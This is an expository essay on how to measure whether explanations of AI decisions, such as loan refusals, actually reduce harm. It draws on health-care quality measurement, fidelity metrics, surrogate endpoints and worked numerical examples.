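# Measuring whether explanations of AI decisions reduce harm

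## Explanations, harm and the two kinds of measure

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that studies how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals, employers and benefit agencies explain decisions that AI makes or advises on, partly because the law requires reasons and partly because they hope to prevent harm. A bank, for example, hopes that a loan officer who can see the reasons for a score will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and that a refused applicant will be able to find a mistake and have the bank correct it.

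Harm here means a bad result for a person, such as a wrongful refusal, an injury or a lost income. An *explanation system* is the part of an AI system, or of the procedure around it, that tells people the reasons for an output or decision. Whether such systems reduce harm is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is thin. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) summarizes past studies as finding little evidence that explanations improve decisions or reliance. Such findings depend very much on what the researchers chose to measure.

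### A refused loan

German Credit is an old dataset of loan applications that researchers often use to test explanation methods. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a model gives one applicant from the dataset a 70% likelihood of credit risk. Approval requires 25% or less, so the application is rejected. A language model then turns the numbers behind the score into a letter. According to the letter, the length of the loan counted most against the applicant, while the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The letter ends by advising the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally about 18 months.

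The published example ends with the letter. A real bank would also involve people, and *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) sketches how that might look. A loan officer, the *decision maker*, sees more than the applicant does: how much each feature contributed to the score, and the model's confidence. The officer can accept the score or override it. Accepting a wrong score is *over-reliance*, overriding a right one is *under-reliance*, and an officer who avoids both has *calibrated reliance*.

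The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the bank's decision is about, and can respond to the refusal in two ways. The first is *recourse*, which means accepting the refusal as correct and changing something, for example by asking for an 18-month loan. The second is to dispute the refusal, perhaps because the bank recorded a debt that the applicant paid off years ago. *Contestability* is the practical ability to do this and have the error corrected. In the scenario that Herrera and colleagues describe, the applicant can send new documents or explain unusual circumstances, and the system passes borderline cases to a human reviewer. An auditor also checks across many applications whether the bank's decisions comply with anti-discrimination law. The auditor is an *overseer*, and *human oversight* is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks.

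If the reviewer finds the paid-off debt and grants the loan, the bank has corrected an error, some weeks late. But the applicant might instead have given up after the letter or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the bank's files would show neither. The files also wouldn't show whether the refusal was a mistake, because that depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, and the bank can't observe repayment of a loan it never made.

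The people in this story could receive quite different things under the name of an explanation:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, as in the officer's breakdown.
- A *counterfactual* explanation is a list of changes that would have produced a different decision. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses one in which each change to a refused applicant's profile appears as an original value and a proposed one.
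- An *example-based* explanation points to similar past cases and how they ended.
- *Written reasons* put the grounds into words, whether as a free letter or as a choice from a fixed list. The mortgage test in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) offers nine codes, among them debt-to-income ratio, credit history and collateral.

Different types of explanation answer different questions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) includes a quiz about a test applicant called Alex, whom an AI declined with a predicted credit score of 31. Participants must say whether on-time payment is the most important factor for all applicants, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. A chart of what contributed to Alex's own score answers neither question.

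Refusals of this sort do reach courts and regulators. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind the 85.96% score of a consumer whose loan application a lender then rejected, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company nearly €500,000 after algorithms rejected credit card applicants with good creditworthiness and the company did not give them adequate reasons, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). Both cases depended on what the company told people, which a court can establish from the paperwork. It is a separate and harder task to find out how many applicants were wrongly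 refused and how much that harmed them.

### Outcome, process and structure

An *outcome measure* records the result for people or decisions. For the bank, it might be the number of creditworthy applicants it turned away or the number of wrong refusals it corrected. A *process measure* records the steps meant to produce a good result. For the bank, it might be how many letters gave a specific reason, how many applicants appealed, or how long the reviewer took.

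The distinction comes from health care. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), by the physician Avedis Donabedian, set out three things that an assessor of doctors and hospitals could look at. Outcome was recovery, restored function or survival. Process was the care itself, judged by whether the doctor took a full history, ordered the right tests and justified the diagnosis. Structure was the setting, meaning equipment, staff qualifications and administration. For an AI decision, structure would include whether the bank employs anyone to hear an appeal. *The Definition of Quality and Approaches to Its Assessment*, a note on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, calls the approach the paradigm for measuring quality in health care.

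Donabedian considered outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care but gave several reasons to use them cautiously. Many things besides the doctor affect whether a patient recovers, some results take decades to appear, and a bad death rate does not show which part of the care went wrong. Process is easier to observe and closer to what a doctor controls, but Donabedian judged the resulting estimates less stable and less final because they rest on a standard of good practice that can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, doctors considered it good medicine to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in a given position. A check against that standard would have approved the treatment even for Navajo patients, who could be crippled by it because they spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle.

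So a process measure is justified only by evidence that the step it measures leads to the result. Donabedian's restatement two decades later, *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (1988), says that detailed information about the causal links between structure, process and outcome is needed before assessment begins. The dispute over explanations of AI decisions is mostly about those links.

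Donabedian's view that means and ends do not separate cleanly also matters for AI. Care is a chain in which each intermediate end is the means to a further one. The paper calls measurements taken partway along this chain "procedural end points" and classifies them as measures of process. They look like results because they record what earlier steps achieved, but they do not show that the patient is better.

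### The measures proposed in *Co-Explainers*

Herrera and colleagues apply the same division to explanation systems. They argue that many AI harms come from breakdowns in the joint work of people and machines, even when the model predicts well. They think a one-off explanation does little about these breakdowns, so they propose an interactive "co-explainer". It gives an explanation, takes questions and objections, updates the explanation or passes the case to a human, and keeps a record for auditors. They collect 50 documented harms, sort them into six groups and suggest explanation tools for each.

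They also propose testing the idea with controlled studies that compare interactive with one-off explanations, and with long-running deployments to track whether reliance improves and harmful behaviour declines. They name five process measures and four outcome measures for these tests, plus three for cases where fair procedure is at stake. They give no formulas, so the third column below is one interpretation of what a bank would count.

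| Listed as | Measure | In the loan case | What a good figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Frequency of challenges | Refused applicants who dispute the refusal | Clearer letters and more mistakes both raise it |
| Process | Quality of challenges | Disputes that point to a specific fact or rule | The reviewer may ignore them |
| Process | Time to escalation | Days until a human reviewer has the case | A fast review can be a poor one |
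| Process | Audit-log completeness | Decisions with a full record | A full record can hold false entries |
| Process | Disclosure of uncertainty | Cases where the officer saw the model's confidence | The officer may not use it |
| Outcome | Recourse success | Applicants who make the suggested change and get the loan | The first refusal may have been wrong |
| Outcome | Errors corrected after challenge | Wrong refusals that the bank reverses | People who never appealed do not appear |
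| Outcome | Reduced over-reliance | Fewer wrong scores that officers accept | Officers may also reject more right ones |
| Outcome | Better detection of high-risk failures | Serious faults that staff notice | Somebody still has to act |
| Procedure | Notice quality | Letters that applicants understand | Understanding a refusal does not undo it |
| Procedure | Appeal usability | Applicants who manage to complete an appeal | The appeal may fail |
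| Procedure | Time to resolution | Days until a final answer | The answer may be wrong |

*Co-Explainers* is a position paper with no new data, and Herrera and colleagues say they have not tested whether their design reduces harm. The list is still useful because it is specific enough to disagree with.

The main problem is that some outcomes are several steps removed from any effect on a person. Over-reliance is one example. When an officer accepts a wrong score, nothing has yet happened to the applicant. A second reviewer may catch the mistake, or the applicant may appeal and win. Over-reliance makes a wrongful refusal more likely, but in Donabedian's terms it is a procedural end point. Detection of failures is another. If an overseer spots a fault but lacks the authority to stop the system, only the detection figure improves.

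Recourse success is closer to what happens to the applicant, but it has a different flaw, which is that it can be perfect even when wrong decisions are never corrected. If the bank wrongly refuses a hundred people who asked for longer loans, and all of them follow the letter's advice to shorten the term and get approved, recourse success is perfect, but they all have higher monthly payments than they needed. Of the four listed outcomes, only errors corrected after challenge counts wrong decisions that were put right, and it covers only people who challenged.

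Herrera and colleagues seem partly aware of this. Their conclusion calls contestability success, trust calibration and recourse latency "harm proxies", which is a fairer name than outcomes. They also warn that an organisation could use a co-explainer for "impact washing", showing off favourable explanations while hiding harmful practice. Process measures such as log completeness lend themselves to this. The problem appeared early in medicine. Donabedian asks whether an assessor who reads patient files is rating the care or the record, and cites a hospital whose pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one operation. The entries had been made, but re-examination showed that the true figure was between 5 and 8%.

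### Why fidelity to the model is no evidence about harm

Few researchers measure even the process steps. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but it would have to miss a great many to raise that share substantially.

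Researchers usually test *fidelity* instead, also called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out three standard ways to compute it. Here $s(x)$ is the score the model gives to its own decision on input $x$, and $R$ is the set of features the explanation singles out.

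- *Comprehensiveness* is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, the drop in the score when the tester deletes those features. A large drop counts as faithful.
- *Sufficiency* is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, the drop when the tester keeps only those features. Here a small drop counts as faithful.
- *Infidelity* applies to feature attributions. The tester shifts the input by random amounts $I$, uses the attribution values $\phi$ to predict the change in the score, and averages the squared error $(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)])^2$. Low is faithful.

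Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so "faithful" has no single meaning even among specialists. A simpler objection to using them to measure harm is that every quantity in the three formulas comes from the model, the input or the explanation. The formulas don't include whether the applicant would have repaid, or anything the officer or the applicant did next. If every customer's repayment history were reversed and the model left unchanged, all the fidelity figures would stay the same.

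*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, for example, rates the German Credit letter fully faithful, with 100% accuracy on the values, directions and ranking of the features it mentions. The letter would have scored the same if a clerk had entered the wrong loan length. High *fidelity* in this sense also would not be enough to establish that a model uses the intended evidence, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cautions. In its experiments with image classifiers, fidelity varied separately from whether a model resisted misleading shortcuts in the data.

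A faithful explanation can even steer a person away from the error. US lenders must send applicants they refuse a notice listing the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues construct an example around these notices. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk (on a log-odds scale), but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard attribution method splits the joint 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a lender that lists only two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. If the lender has the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

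*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often a related problem occurs, in which the reason given for a decision is true but acting on it doesn't help. In one case, the rules for US public housing bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home. A language model correctly tells a family barred on both grounds that its assets are too high. The family brings its assets under the limit, reapplies, and is refused again because of the home.

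Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models across seven such rule systems, checking by computation whether any change to the facts an explanation cited could reverse the refusal. Fidelity meant that the explanation gave a reason that had actually triggered the refusal. Arunkumar measured how well fidelity identified the explanations that could help, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen helpful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, where 0.5 is chance. For refusals with a single reason, fidelity reached 0.93 among the smaller open models. For refusals with several reasons, it fell to 0.49 across all 20 models. A strong AI judge did no better when asked whether the reasons were correct, but it could identify the unhelpful explanations when asked whether acting on the reasons would work.

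These results were computed without anyone actually reapplying, and the sampled refusals do not reflect how often real applicants fail on several counts. The study also assumes that the rules and recorded facts are correct, so it covers recourse but not wrongful refusals. Within those limits, it is good evidence that an explanation's fidelity and usefulness can differ, and that which one a tester measures depends on the question asked.

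Fidelity is still useful. If a lender refuses someone because of a protected characteristic such as race but writes "insufficient income", the notice is unfaithful, and an applicant who believes it will appeal on the wrong point or not at all. Fidelity is best treated as a process measure, taken very early, before anyone has read the explanation.

### Where AI ethics measures sit

The wider field also tends to measure things close to the model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers that propose ways to measure whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. They extracted 791 measures from 257 papers and recorded which part of the system each one assesses. Some measures assess more than one part, so the percentages for the parts add up to more than 100%.

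| Part of the system | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

Explanations are grouped under transparency. About two thirds of the 167 transparency measures assess the model or its output, and about a third assess what happens between the output and a user.

Rismani and colleagues borrow from safety engineering the distinction between a *hazard*, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm itself, which is an adverse experience in someone's life. A low fidelity score signals a hazard because the explanation may mislead its reader. A high rate of users accepting an AI's suggestions also signals a hazard. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%)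 came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so for most of them a bank would not know which results should worry it. No paper discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although many harms build up slowly.

The review has limitations that affect how far its findings can be taken. Deciding which hazard or harm a measure relates to requires judgement. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures, and the lead author then coded most of the rest. The database search covered computing publications from January 2017 to August 2023, before much of the current use of language models to write explanations. More important, the review looked for papers that propose a measure. Studies that counted a hospital's injuries before and after it changed its alerts, or followed benefit appeals to their outcome, would probably have appeared in medical or legal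 journals, which the search did not cover.

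## Theory: what a measure of harm reduction has to estimate

To find out whether explanations reduce harm, a bank has to compare the decisions its loan officers make when they see only the AI's recommendation with the decisions they make when they also see an explanation. The quantity it wants is the difference in expected loss:

$$HR = \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{AI}] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{AI and explanation}], \qquad L = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

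For each decision, $e_k$ is 1 if the decision is an error of type $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is a weight for the severity of that error. A positive $HR$ means the explanation reduces harm. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the explanation, but the bank can attach explanations to a random half of applications and compare the averages of the two halves.

Suppose an officer judges each application before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the two disagree on 100 applications. Each application can only be approved or refused, so exactly one of the two is right each time. Fifty of the applicants have salaries, and the AI is right about 45 of them. The other fifty are self-employed, with irregular incomes that the AI handles badly, and it is right about only 15 of them.

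With no explanation, the officer follows the AI on 35 applications from each group. With a breakdown of the features behind each score, the officer notices the irregular incomes more and follows the AI on 45 salaried applicants and 25 self-employed ones. With a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, the officer becomes more sceptical and follows it on 25 applications from each group. Within each group, the officer chooses at random which applications to follow the AI on, so the figures below are averages.

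| Who decides | AI advice followed | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, no AI | – | – | – | 60 |
| AI, no officer | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Officer with AI | 70 | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Officer with AI and breakdown | 70 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Officer with AI and warning | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If every error has a weight of 1, the breakdown has an $HR$ of 12 and the warning has an $HR$ of −4.

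### Compared with what?

Those figures use the same AI without an explanation as the *comparator*, the condition against which the bank judges the explanation. Other comparators give different results for the breakdown, which prevents 26 errors compared with officers who have no AI, 6 compared with the AI deciding alone, and 16 compared with the warning. Officers who see the warning make 10 fewer errors than officers with no AI, but removing the warning and keeping the AI would prevent 4 more. A vendor who compares officers who have the full product with officers who have no AI therefore attributes the AI's effect to the explanation.

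In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US physicians consultation cases and randomly varied whether they could use an AI chatbot. The physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than with conventional resources, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The same assisted physicians can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison, although the trial varied access to AI, not explanations. The study also compared AI with doing nothing. Inaction had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual AI models.

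A good way to test an explanation is to compare it with a fake one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI's help. Compared with seeing the AI's verdict alone, also seeing a heatmap of the words behind it raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while a heatmap of random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their accuracy, and the content of the heatmaps may have contributed little.

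*Beyond Proxy Metrics* recommends including a no-explanation control whenever researchers rank explanations. One of the studies it builds on gave each of 70 healthcare professionals one of three explanation dashboards to help them improve a model. Those with the combined dashboard improved the model most. This result helps someone choose among the three dashboards, but because every group received explanations, it can't establish that any dashboard was better than no explanation.

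It may seem odd that a person with AI advice could do worse than the same person without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that, for a class of loss functions that includes squared error, the benefit of AI advice splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss of human alone} - \text{loss of human with AI} = \text{value of the AI's information} - \text{penalty for misusing it}$$

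The value is what a perfect user could gain from the AI beyond what the human already knows. The penalty is the expected gap between the perfect user's decisions and the ones people actually make. Amin and colleagues focus on a mistake called correlation neglect. An officer who notices a short credit history and then sees a poor score based partly on that history may treat them as two separate pieces of bad news. In their model, this double-counting causes a weak AI to make people's decisions worse when its information overlaps moderately with theirs. When most of the information overlaps, it is best to leave the decision entirely to either the person or the AI.

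The model doesn't include explanations, but it suggests where they could help. If the officer can already see everything the AI saw, an explanation can't add to the value of the information. It can only reduce the penalty, perhaps by showing that the score is based on a credit history the officer has already considered.

### How much each error weighs

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose that, without an explanation, 15 of the officer's 46 errors are wrongful refusals and 31 are loans that the borrower can't repay. With the breakdown, the officer makes 34 errors, 17 of each kind. The breakdown adds 2 wrongful refusals and prevents 14 bad loans, so it reduces harm only if a wrongful refusal is less than seven times as bad as a bad loan. Someone who counts only harm to applicants might well consider it more than seven times as bad.

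Choosing the weights always involves judgment, but it can be done carefully. Wu and colleagues had three physicians independently rate each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale that combines how appropriate the action is with how much harm could follow from taking or omitting it. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did. More than 80% of the severe errors by AI systems were failures to recommend something, so a measure that ignored omissions would have missed most of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The ratings also cover only medical harm to the patient, so they leave out financial harm, such as bankruptcy caused by an effective treatment.

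*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests how much the choice of weights matters for AI systems that answer questions about medical images and abstain when they are unsure. It sorts the questions into three tiers of harm and compares equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. But on one dataset, the steepest weights roughly halved the share of the workload that the systems could handle within a 20% error limit, while on another that share rose slightly. So a ranking of explanations may stay the same under different weights even when the estimated size of the benefit changes. In the loan example, however, whether there is any benefit at all depends on the weights.

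A bank can deal with this by publishing the break-even weight, here seven, and letting readers decide whether their own weight is above or below it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a more cautious method for when nobody knows the right weights. The method calculates the potential benefit under a family of scoring rules, which penalise missed cases and false alarms in different proportions, and reports the lowest result.

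### What an explanation could add at best

It would be helpful to know before a trial whether an explanation has any room to improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* estimates this with an imaginary ideal agent, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility here is just loss with the sign reversed. The method compares several scores:

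- The *baseline*, $R_\varnothing$, is the agent's score when it knows only the overall frequencies and so has to treat every case alike.
- The *benchmark*, $R_X$, is the agent's score when it also sees the features $X$ of each case.
- The *theoretic value* of an explanation, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain by making better use of the features.
- The *human-complementary value*, $R_X - R_{A^H}$, is the part of the benchmark that the agent could not reach by seeing only the decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation.
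- The *behavioural value*, $B - B_{\neg E}$, is the average score of real people with the explanation minus their average score without it.

The behavioural value is the same quantity as $HR$. The others indicate how large it could be.

The ideal agent in these definitions receives no explanation. An explanation is computed from the features and the AI's output, so an agent that already makes perfect use of both would learn nothing from it. Explanations can therefore help only people who miss something in that information. The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every type of explanation. If treating every case alike already works nearly as well as possible, no explanation can help much.

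In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds nothing scores 0, and not doing one scores 0.5. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Existing decisions captured little of this possible improvement. But the four types of explanation tested contained little useful information that those decisions lacked, so most of the benefit would have to come from a doctor looking at the X-ray again with the explanation's help. The researchers derived the existing decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for describing how doctors decide.

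The comparison between two older experiments is more convincing. In the hotel review experiment, people's own judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the explanations improved their accuracy. In an experiment on whether product reviews were positive, people's unaided decisions already reflected almost all the information in most of the explanations. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without explanations.

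### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

People who fall short of the benchmark may be following the AI too much or too little overall, or following it in the wrong cases. The usual definition of calibrated reliance, as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, doesn't distinguish these problems. It also depends on hindsight about whether each recommendation was right. In the loan example, an officer who can tell applicants apart only by employment type does best by following the AI on all 50 salaried applicants and none of the self-employed ones, but still accepts 5 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 right ones.

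Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems. They look at cases where the human's own judgement differs from the AI's, and define the *reliance level* as the share of those cases in which the final decision goes with the AI. They then use four scores:

- $R_\varnothing$ is the better of always following the AI and always following the human. (This differs from the baseline in the biopsy example, which ignores both.) In the loan example it is 60 correct decisions.
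- $R$ is the score of an ideal agent who chooses between the two case by case, here 80.
- $R^m$ is the score of an ideal agent who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but may choose the cases.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

With $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ as the unit, the two losses are:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

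Without an explanation, the officer follows the AI 70 times and gets 54 decisions right. An ideal agent who also followed the AI 70 times would do so for all 50 salaried applicants and 20 of the self-employed, and would get 72 decisions right.

| Condition | $R^m$ | $B$ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 72 | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AI and breakdown | 72 | 66 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
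| AI and warning | 80 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

The breakdown helps even though the officer follows the AI as often as before, so a study that recorded only the rate of agreement would find no effect. The warning brings reliance to the ideal 50% but makes the decisions worse, because the officer becomes sceptical of good and bad advice alike.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations did not improve people's answers to law school admission questions and suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss. Telling these users to trust the AI less would not have solved the problem, because they needed help recognising which answers were wrong.

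The method requires researchers to record what people would have decided without the AI. Many studies don't do this, and doing it may change how people treat the advice. The method also assumes that people choose between two recommendations, so it doesn't suit decisions where they can settle on something in between, such as a loan amount. When each case is unique, as with written reviews, the ideal agent can be scored as if it had the answers in advance, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for its score.

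When $\Delta$ is small, dividing by it can make a few bad decisions look like an enormous loss. In the hotel review experiment, $\Delta$ was small because the AI was so much better than the participants that choosing case by case hardly improved on always following it. The number of errors is therefore worth reporting as well.

### When a process measure can stand in for harm

Measuring harm directly takes time, and severe errors are rare enough that a trial may need a great many decisions to detect a change. Researchers can instead use a *surrogate measure*, which replaces the outcome they care about with one that is quicker or cheaper to observe. Medical researchers often do this, for example when they report blood pressure instead of strokes. Researchers studying explanations do it when they report how often officers accept wrong advice or how many people file challenges.

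The explanation has to change the surrogate, and that change has to predict a change in harm. The second condition is hard to meet. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of evidence for it. The first is that individuals with a better surrogate have better outcomes. The second is that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome, which researchers can establish only by comparing many trials that measured both. Systolic blood pressure has the second kind of evidence for blood pressure drugs, from 123 trials with 613,815 participants, but many other surrogates lack it. In a review of cancer trials that the paper cites, treatment effects on 52% of the surrogates correlated only weakly with effects on survival.

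Evidence about individuals is not enough because a treatment can affect the outcome by another route. Doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and regulators approved a drug that reduced the irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that patients who took it were significantly more likely to die, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves a surrogate (here, irregular heartbeats) that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

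*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out. If higher values are better for both measures, they are:

1. People with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
2. The treatment does not lower the surrogate.
3. Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment does not make the outcome worse.

The heart drug violated the third, and so does the warning in the loan example. With the warning, the officer accepts 20 wrong recommendations instead of 28. Each of these acceptances is an error, so the surrogate is about as closely linked to harm as a surrogate could be. Yet total errors rise from 46 to 50, because the officer also rejects 12 more right recommendations. Over-reliance is therefore not a safe surrogate by itself. Measuring under-reliance as well fixes the problem in this example, but it would still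 miss the harm if the officer took so long to read explanations that applicants lost the house they wanted to buy.

Even when these conditions hold, they guarantee only that the surrogate correctly predicts the direction of the effect on harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) treats this as the minimum requirement. To estimate how much harm an explanation prevents, researchers would need something like the blood pressure trials. A surrogate that works in one setting may also fail in another, so a hospital would need new evidence before relying on a link found among loan officers between accepting wrong advice and harm.

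### The number of challenges

Challenge counts are easy to collect and appear first on Herrera and colleagues' list of process measures. They are also a particularly poor surrogate. The expected number of challenges to $N$ refusals is

$$C = N\,[\,q\,c_w + (1-q)\,c_r\,]$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals that are wrong, $c_w$ is the chance that a wrongly refused person challenges, and $c_r$ is the chance that a rightly refused person does. Better notices should raise $c_w$, because people can see the mistake. Worse decisions raise $q$. Both increase $C$.

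Take 1,000 refusals, let 5% of rightly refused people challenge in every scenario, and suppose that reviewers correct every wrong refusal that reaches them.

| Scenario | Wrong refusals | Wrongly refused who challenge | Total challenges | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 65 | 80 |
| Better notices | 100 | 50% | 95 | 50 |
| Worse decisions | 300 | 20% | 95 | 240 |
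| Better notices and better decisions | 40 | 50% | 68 | 20 |

Challenges can rise from 65 to 95 whether uncorrected errors fall sharply or triple. In the last scenario, three quarters of the harm disappears while the number of challenges barely changes. A drop in challenges is equally hard to interpret, since people may have fewer grievances or may have given up. Challenge counts therefore fail the first condition above, because more challenges do not consistently accompany either more or less harm.

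An experiment can remove part of the ambiguity. If a bank sends a clearer notice to a random half of the people it has already refused, both halves will contain about the same share of mistaken refusals, so any difference in challenges comes from the notice. The bank still has to find out whether the extra challenges came from people it had wrongly refused. It could estimate this by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones. That review would measure errors directly, so the number of challenges would matter much less.

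### Harms that don't fit the formula

The formula needs a *ground truth*, a correct answer for scoring each decision. The bank does not know whether the people it refuses would have repaid, though it could find out for a small random sample by approving them and waiting. A panel of experts can provide a substitute, as in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but then the formula measures departures from the panel's opinion. Some decisions, such as which of two families most deserves a council flat, have no answer that everyone would accept as correct, even in hindsight. The method in *Explanations are a Means to an End* requires a definable true state. Without one, a researcher can at most score the decisions by several defensible standards and see whether the explanation helps under all of them.

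A second difficulty is that averages don't show who gains and who loses. In the loan example, the breakdown cuts errors from 17 to 9 among salaried applicants, but only from 29 to 25 among the self-employed. Both groups have fewer errors, but the self-employed go from 1.7 times as many as salaried applicants to 2.8 times as many. Reporting the loss for each group shows this, as long as the researchers know which groups to look at.

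Effects on individuals are harder to estimate. If the breakdown prevents 12 errors on balance, it could have corrected 12 decisions and spoiled none, or corrected 46 and spoiled 34. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call the spoiled decisions *counterfactual harm*. Data alone can't show how many there are, because nobody sees the same decision made both with and without the help. They study systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers and require a choice from it. An expert who would have found the right answer alone can't choose it if it isn't on the list. By assuming that shorter lists never make it harder to pick a right answer that is on them, they can estimate the harm from decisions that experts made unaided. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be checked.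 A weaker assumption, about averages, can be tested but gives only a range for the harm. In their data, more accurate systems did not always cause less counterfactual harm, so a designer had to trade accuracy against harm.

Some harms also fall on a group as a whole. Forty wrongful refusals in one neighbourhood might lead shops to close and residents to conclude that there is no point in applying, whereas the same number scattered across a city would harm only the individual applicants. Adding up losses one decision at a time gives the same total in both cases. The formula can include group harms if $L$ depends on the whole pattern of decisions, but then the bank has to compare entire branches or towns with and without explanations, and it has far fewer of those than applicants.

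The last difficulty is about values. Some benefits of a fair procedure are outcomes that a researcher can include in the loss. For example, a refused applicant who gets no reasons may feel humiliated or waste weeks guessing at them. But many people also think that decision-makers owe applicants reasons and a hearing even if these change neither the decision nor how anyone feels about it. On that view, a bank that stops explaining its refusals does something wrong even if $HR$ is zero.

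The argument for giving this a weight in the formula is that organisations already trade it against other things. Suppose a bank could replace 1,000 appeal hearings with a second automated check that prevents 5 more wrongful refusals. If it keeps the hearings, it is treating 200 hearings as worth at least as much as preventing one wrongful refusal. Writing that number down gives other people a chance to object to a trade the bank is already making.

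The argument against a common scale is that it would let a bank make up for unfair treatment with gains elsewhere. A bank with a sufficiently accurate AI could refuse to give anyone reasons and still report a reduction in harm. It could also use courteous letters to offset wrongful refusals in the total. Evidence can correct an estimate of how many errors an explanation prevents, but no experiment could show that a hearing is worth a two-hundredth of a wrongful refusal rather than a twentieth, and the choice of weight would often determine the result.

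For reporting, the case against combining harm reduction and procedure into one figure seems stronger. A bank can publish its harm reduction and its procedural record separately, and set a minimum standard of reasons and review that no gain in accuracy can offset. The exchange rate between the two is still worth calculating when someone proposes to cut hearings beyond those the minimum requires, so that they know what trade they would be accepting.

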